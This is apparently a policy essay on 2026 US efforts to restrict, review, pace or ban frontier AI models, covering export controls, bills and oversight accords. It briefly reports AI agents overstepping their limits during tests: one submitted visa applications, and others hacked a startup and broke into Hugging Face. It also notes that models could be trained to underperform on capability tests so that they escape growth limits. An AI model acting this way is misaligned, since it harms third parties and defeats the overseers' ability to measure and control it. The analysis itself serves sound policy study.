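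Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. They could still use the company's older models. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took Mythos 5 away from people protecting computer systems.

The letter gave a general reason for the order, but Anthropic complained that it gave no specific details of the security concern. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared the model's use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic had to learn about the finding behind the order from conversations with officials.

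The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

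In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick said he could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The ban lasted less than three weeks, but these promises may affect Anthropic's releases for years.

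### How strong was the evidence?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If these results are right, the shutdown did very little to limit what attackers could do.

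Government officials described the danger differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

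Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban prompted by a weakness in the old safeguards.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and its tests covered only the technique Amazon had found. Officials who learn of one weakness in a widely used model must decide what to do before they know whether there are worse ones. A few days' pause to check would have been easier to defend than 18 days without a published finding, especially since other companies' models with similar abilities stayed available.

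To fix the reported problem, Anthropic added a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for this. The scale would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on what it adds to existing tools.

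### Did the government have the authority?

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license to export something. Rozenshtein says these letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had used them before, including to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world.

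The Commerce Department could act quickly partly because no other department had to agree that the danger was real. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users receive only the model's answers, never its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export-control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, although the order covered nearly all foreigners.

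The government could reply that a model's answers can leak the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a huge number of them. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this, which is called *distillation*. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument weak because the same rule doesn't count it as an export to give a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

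In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted that existing law covered it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. A short-lived order is therefore hard to test in court, even if it does a lot of damage.

### Does a new model need approval?

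OpenAI's next release shows how a voluntary system can work. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 partners. It had expected to release the model in stages, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had not expected the government to approve each customer. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it was starting small at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

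CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received approval from the government. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, but Kessler better described what happens in practice. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

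That seems right for the strongest models in the summer of 2026, at least when officials objected. A company could legally have released such a model without asking, but it would have risked a letter like Anthropic's. The process may have become more routine since then. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of the company's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

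An informal system can move quickly and adapt to each model. It also makes favoritism easier, because officials don't have to apply the same published standard to everyone. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and that the defense secretary celebrated the ban. The later limits on GPT-5.6 make it less likely that the government was only retaliating against Anthropic, although OpenAI got a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

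### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord. (The same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
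- A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is better designed for self-improving agents than the June review. Monitoring during training could catch a dangerous research agent before release, and monitoring after release could reveal some of what customers' agents are learning. However, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

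The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force responsible for the accord, began work within weeks, chaired by the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. By mid-October, the task force was telling companies to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

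Agreeing on dates took about nine weeks from the signing. The companies promised to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer promise about the board committees, which the companies "will aim to" convene by the end of January.

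Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet its own deadline and learn nothing about its models for another year. Companies also face no penalty for missing the dates. Journalists and investors can at least check whether companies keep their public promises, and the government could still turn to export controls if a company ignored it.

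### Italy and China in 2023

Italy had already shown that a regulator could take a chatbot offline quickly. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy about a day later. The regulator acted over concerns about privacy and children rather than dangerous abilities. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, hadn't properly informed people, and didn't check users' ages.

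ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and a question about age. This ban lasted longer than the American one but was better run. The regulator published its reasons at the start, later listed what OpenAI had to change, and chose a boundary the company could enforce. OpenAI could estimate which users were in Italy from their internet connections, so people elsewhere kept their access. Anthropic had no similar way to identify foreigners, so it had to apply the American order about foreigners to everyone.

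China acted quickly through general rules. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, issued the final version in July and put it into force on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Regulators changed the draft substantially after public comments. It would have required AI output to be true and accurate, while the final rules asked providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Regulators also called the rules "interim", which made later revision easier. The four-month process from draft to enforcement was far slower than sending an emergency letter, but it left time to correct mistakes, and the rules applied to every company offering such services to the Chinese public.

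### Copied skills and public weights

All these actions worked on *hosted* models, which run on computers the company controls. An agent like Voyager would stop learning when its hosted model went offline, because it needs the model to write new programs.

If GPT-4 were shut down, Voyager's skill library would survive, because the finished programs are on the user's computer and run without GPT-4. The user could also connect the agent to another model. The agent would probably do worse with a weaker model, so shutting down the best one could still limit the harm. But the shutdown would not remove a dangerous skill that the agent had already saved or shared.

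The government might be able to restrict the skill itself. American export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some AI output. A program for breaking into computers might qualify. Officials would first have to learn that the program existed and who had it, and a ban on exporting it wouldn't delete copies already abroad.

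Models with public weights are even harder to recall. An order could stop an American developer from distributing more copies, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Fable 5 demonstration, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have shut down those earlier models.

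An order against a whole model is also a crude response to one agent that has learned something dangerous, because it would cut off every other user when the provider could suspend the account behind the agent. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect misuse, so it may be able to find that account. A ban on foreign customers would not affect an agent that is still inside a laboratory. In July an OpenAI agent hacked a startup during a test, which led two members of Congress to propose an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

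## Could governments slow AI development instead of speeding up regulation?

Governments could probably slow the leading AI companies, because there are few of them and they need enormous numbers of chips. No US law does this yet, but a draft bill in Congress would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Such a limit would affect new models and automated research much more than an agent like Voyager that writes its own skills.

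Most proposals for closing the gap try to make official responses faster. Slowing development works on the other half of the problem. If AI improves at a rate $r$ and a rule takes a time $L$ to arrive, the technology will by then have moved on by

$$\Delta = rL$$

The AI Act took 39 months. If Epoch's index kept rising at its recent rate of 14 points a year, it would rise about 46 points over that time. Halving the rate would cut the rise to about 23 points, and so would passing the law in half the time.

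### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the open letter Pacing the Frontier. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signers included chief executives and chief scientists. The programmer Simon Willison reported a later total of 1,324 signers, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

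The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier, according to Fortune (2026), and wanted the US government to support an international effort to build them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked to prepare mechanisms for later use, which is less than asking for a slowdown. One of their main worries was recursive self-improvement, with companies under intense pressure to compete.

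The signers' central argument, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that no company or country can slow progress alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that races alone gets 4, and one that slows down alone gets 0. Racing gives each company a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.

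A law can change this result by making racing expensive. If officials catch a racing company with probability $q$ and impose a penalty $F$, slowing down pays better when

$$qF > 1$$

With a one-in-two chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than 2. Weak checking therefore calls for much larger penalties.

The assumed payoffs may also be wrong. An executive who thinks racing could end in loss of control might prefer that all companies be cautious, even over racing alone. That executive's company would willingly slow down if it could be sure its rivals were doing the same, so it needs reliable checks on them more than it needs large fines.

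### Amodei's waiting period

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September, he called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for frontier companies, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

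His most specific proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. At 14 points a year, that is only about 2 to 3.5 points of progress. But a fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If each new model adds $g$ points and takes $T$ months to build, and each wait lasts $w$ months, yearly growth is

$$r=\frac{12g}{T+w}$$

The table assumes that each model adds 7 points and that the company makes no progress during a three-month wait.

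| Time to build each model | Yearly growth without the wait | Yearly growth with the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 points | 9 points |
| 3 months | 28 points | 14 points |
| 1 month | 84 points | 21 points |

Growth could not exceed 28 points a year, however fast the research became. The rule's real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep helping with research during the wait. Still, the design is attractive because it would slow development only a little at today's speed but a lot during an intelligence explosion.

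A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger". The FDA faces a similar problem with medical software, and its solution would work here too. Regulators would compare each new model with the last one that went through the wait, not just with its immediate predecessor.

A wait of two or three months would also help outside testers, some of whom have had only days with a new model. Because the wait covers a model's use in research, it would apply inside the company, where most current rules have little effect.

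### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

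| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Regulator | Commerce Department, with powers for its testing center, CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
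| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary can stop a release and issue emergency orders | A company needs approval before release | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| Use inside the company | Evaluators test models before internal use | The approval requirement applies to release | The July version required large developers to report risks from internal use |

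The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published the sponsors' plans on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The plans include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would give clear legal authority for the kind of order that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June on doubtful grounds.

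Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. Under such a system, OpenAI would have needed permission to release GPT-5.6, whereas in June officials could only ask it to hold back.

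The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July version, including Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised bill. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July version required a public report on each new or "substantially modified" model and set penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. One continuing violation would cost at most $365 million a year, which might not deter a company that spends billions on computing.

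*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the July sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), safety and consumer groups asked the Senate to go further, with binding government standards and independent checks before companies use a model internally. SAFE comes closest to what they wanted on both points.

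None of the bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### How would anyone measure a limit on growth?

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. The bill would let CAISI require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also require certain levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Since companies would specify the bounds, how much the bounds slow development may depend on whether CAISI can reject loose ones.

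A limit on capabilities needs a way to measure them, and the best available measures are rough. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 was 7 points wide, or 3.5 either side of the middle. If two models have independent errors of that size, the error in the difference between them is about

$$\sqrt{3.5^2+3.5^2}\approx 5$$

A measured gain of 7 points, half a year's normal progress, could reflect a true gain of anywhere from 2 to 12 points. The errors may partly cancel if the models take the same tests, but a company accused of going slightly too fast could still plausibly argue that the excess was measurement error. It could also avoid a violation by training a model to do worse on the tests used to measure progress.

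Inputs are easier to count. Inspectors can check how many chips a data center has and estimate how hard they are running. But computing power is only part of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute would still grow threefold if regulators froze computing power, because algorithms would keep getting more efficient. If automated research then doubled the pace of those gains, growth would return to the normal ninefold without a single new chip. (A freeze would probably slow those gains as well, because testing new algorithms takes computing power.)

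A rule on human oversight comes closest to addressing the danger the letter's signers had in mind. Regulators could limit the share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which Anthropic put at 26% in August. It would be difficult to define "meaningful" oversight. At OpenAI, a person who tried to check all of the agents' work would have to review almost six days' worth of it each day.

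A workable rule would have to specify which decisions need a person's full attention, such as starting a large training run, changing a safety test or giving an agent new permissions. This would slow research less than a limit on growth while still keeping people in charge of the steps that are hardest to undo.

### Who would check?

METR's review of Anthropic put the company's speedup just below its own threshold. Under a legal limit, a difference that small could determine whether a company had to stop a training run, and its lawyers would contest the assumptions behind the estimate.

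SAFE's evaluators would have a big advantage over METR if they worked inside the company and could read its logs. They would also be government employees, so the company could not choose friendlier ones. But CAISI would have to compete with the companies being inspected to hire enough people who could do the work.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organizations instead. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so "freezing" perfect rules in place won't work. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve their methods, but it could also reward the least demanding verifiers.

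The July FRONTIER Act anticipated this problem by requiring the regulator to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill established the responsible official, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, in a single line of its definitions. That official would also have to license the verifiers, set minimum standards for safety frameworks and decide what counts as a substantial modification. A new office could easily spend its first year on those tasks alone.

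### Would a limit catch an agent's new skills?

Like compute thresholds, a limit on training inputs would miss any new skills an agent acquires. A limit on capabilities might work better if regulators tested whole agents, but it would work only for the agents they knew about.

In Yuan and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, agents did far better with different software around the same model. A freeze on new models would have allowed all of that improvement. A freeze might even encourage such improvements, since engineers who can't train a better model have more reason to work on the software around the one they have.

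The definition of "substantially modified" could cover some of these gains. A regulator might decide, for example, that giving a model long-term memory or a much better scaffold counts. This would work for changes the developer makes, but not for programs that a customer's agent writes later.

SAFE's liability rule may be more useful against harmful skills than its growth limit. According to Hashim and colleagues, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer that had to pay for an agent's break-in would have a reason to watch what such agents were learning, although courts would still have to decide who was responsible for a skill the agent wrote on someone else's computer.

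A growth limit looks much more promising for self-improving agents inside a lab. If a research agent rewrites its own scaffold and speeds up work on the next model, evaluators can see the effect in the pace of research or the level of human oversight, even if the agent's weights never change.

### Eighteen months is a long wait

The Commerce Secretary would get SAFE's emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index would rise by

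$$14 \times 1.5 = 21$$

points in that time. This is slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Starting from Claude Fable 5.2's 174, it would take the record to about 195.

Even this may be too low. The record rose from 153 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, so the same 21-point gain took only 12 months. At that pace, the record would rise by more than 30 points in 18 months. Comparing dates just after a new record exaggerates the trend a little, but regulators writing the rules in early 2027 should still expect to apply them to models far better than any they have tested.

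Some delay makes sense, because the government first has to hire evaluators and write standards, and the EU postponed its rules when standards were late. But a waiting period like Amodei's needs much less preparation than a numerical limit on growth, so Congress could start it sooner and leave the harder measurements for later.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Former AI czar David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the companies they are supposed to control. Amodei's company is one of the leaders in AI, and a slowdown could help it stay there.

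Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, supplies a different kind of evidence for the suspicion. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Unlike Sacks's charge, which suggests rules that burden Anthropic's rivals, the draft suggests rules that barely burden Anthropic itself.

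A growth limit may or may not protect the leaders, depending on how officials write it. If every company may improve its best model by 10 points a year, a company at 160 could never catch one at 174 that used its full allowance. A ceiling on the most advanced models would hold back only the leaders and let others catch up. Small companies could be exempt, as in the July FRONTIER Act, which tied coverage to spending on AI research. Rep. Scott Franklin praised this in a statement on Capitol Releases because it would spare startups.

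Antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown, since competitors may not simply agree to produce less. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

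Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). A law that orders each company to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement among themselves. American companies can also generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules.

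Foreign competition is a more serious objection. If an American company leads by 7 points and slows its growth to 7 points a year, a foreign rival that keeps improving by 14 points a year will catch up in one year. If the rival publishes its weights, anyone can download a model as strong as the one American officials were trying to delay.

But foreign companies may not be able to maintain their pace. Some learn from American models through distillation, and the Chinese company Moonshot has relied on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost those chips entirely. The United States could therefore probably slow down for a few months without losing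 its lead. A slowdown of several years would need an agreement with China that both sides could verify.

Slowing AI also delays its benefits, including medical research and better tools for defending computers. How much is lost depends on which use the government delays. Unlike the June shutdown, Amodei's wait would not by itself keep a new model from customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations take years to adopt new technology. Their argument is usually a reason to leave AI companies alone, but if they are right, it also suggests that a short delay would do little harm. A hospital still learning to use last year's model, for example, loses little when the next one arrives three months late.

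Dean Ball proposes regulating companies rather than models, which governments could do without slowing AI development. For recursive self-improvement, this could mean requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, protect employees who raise concerns and let outsiders check their safeguards. Such rules don't depend on disputed measures of capability and could start early, but officials would still need the power to stop research if the checks showed it was moving too fast to control.

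### Stopping altogether

Others think slowing down isn't enough. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would end only if scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The institute also signed the September letter to the Senate, so it evidently thinks binding standards are worth having even without a ban.

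Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 23 September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). A new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

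Pausing AI development until the rules are ready would give companies a strong incentive to help officials finish them. At present, companies can keep developing while officials argue, so they lose nothing if the process takes years. But a pause would also encourage companies to press for weak rules, and it could last a long time, judging by how late Europe's technical standards have been.

A permanent ban on superintelligence raises the measurement problem again, because regulators would have to recognize that developers were getting close before anyone had built it. If they waited for clear evidence, they might act too late, but a limit set well below superintelligence would probably forbid some useful and harmless systems. The ban would also leave today's models in use, along with any agents that are still using them to learn new skills.
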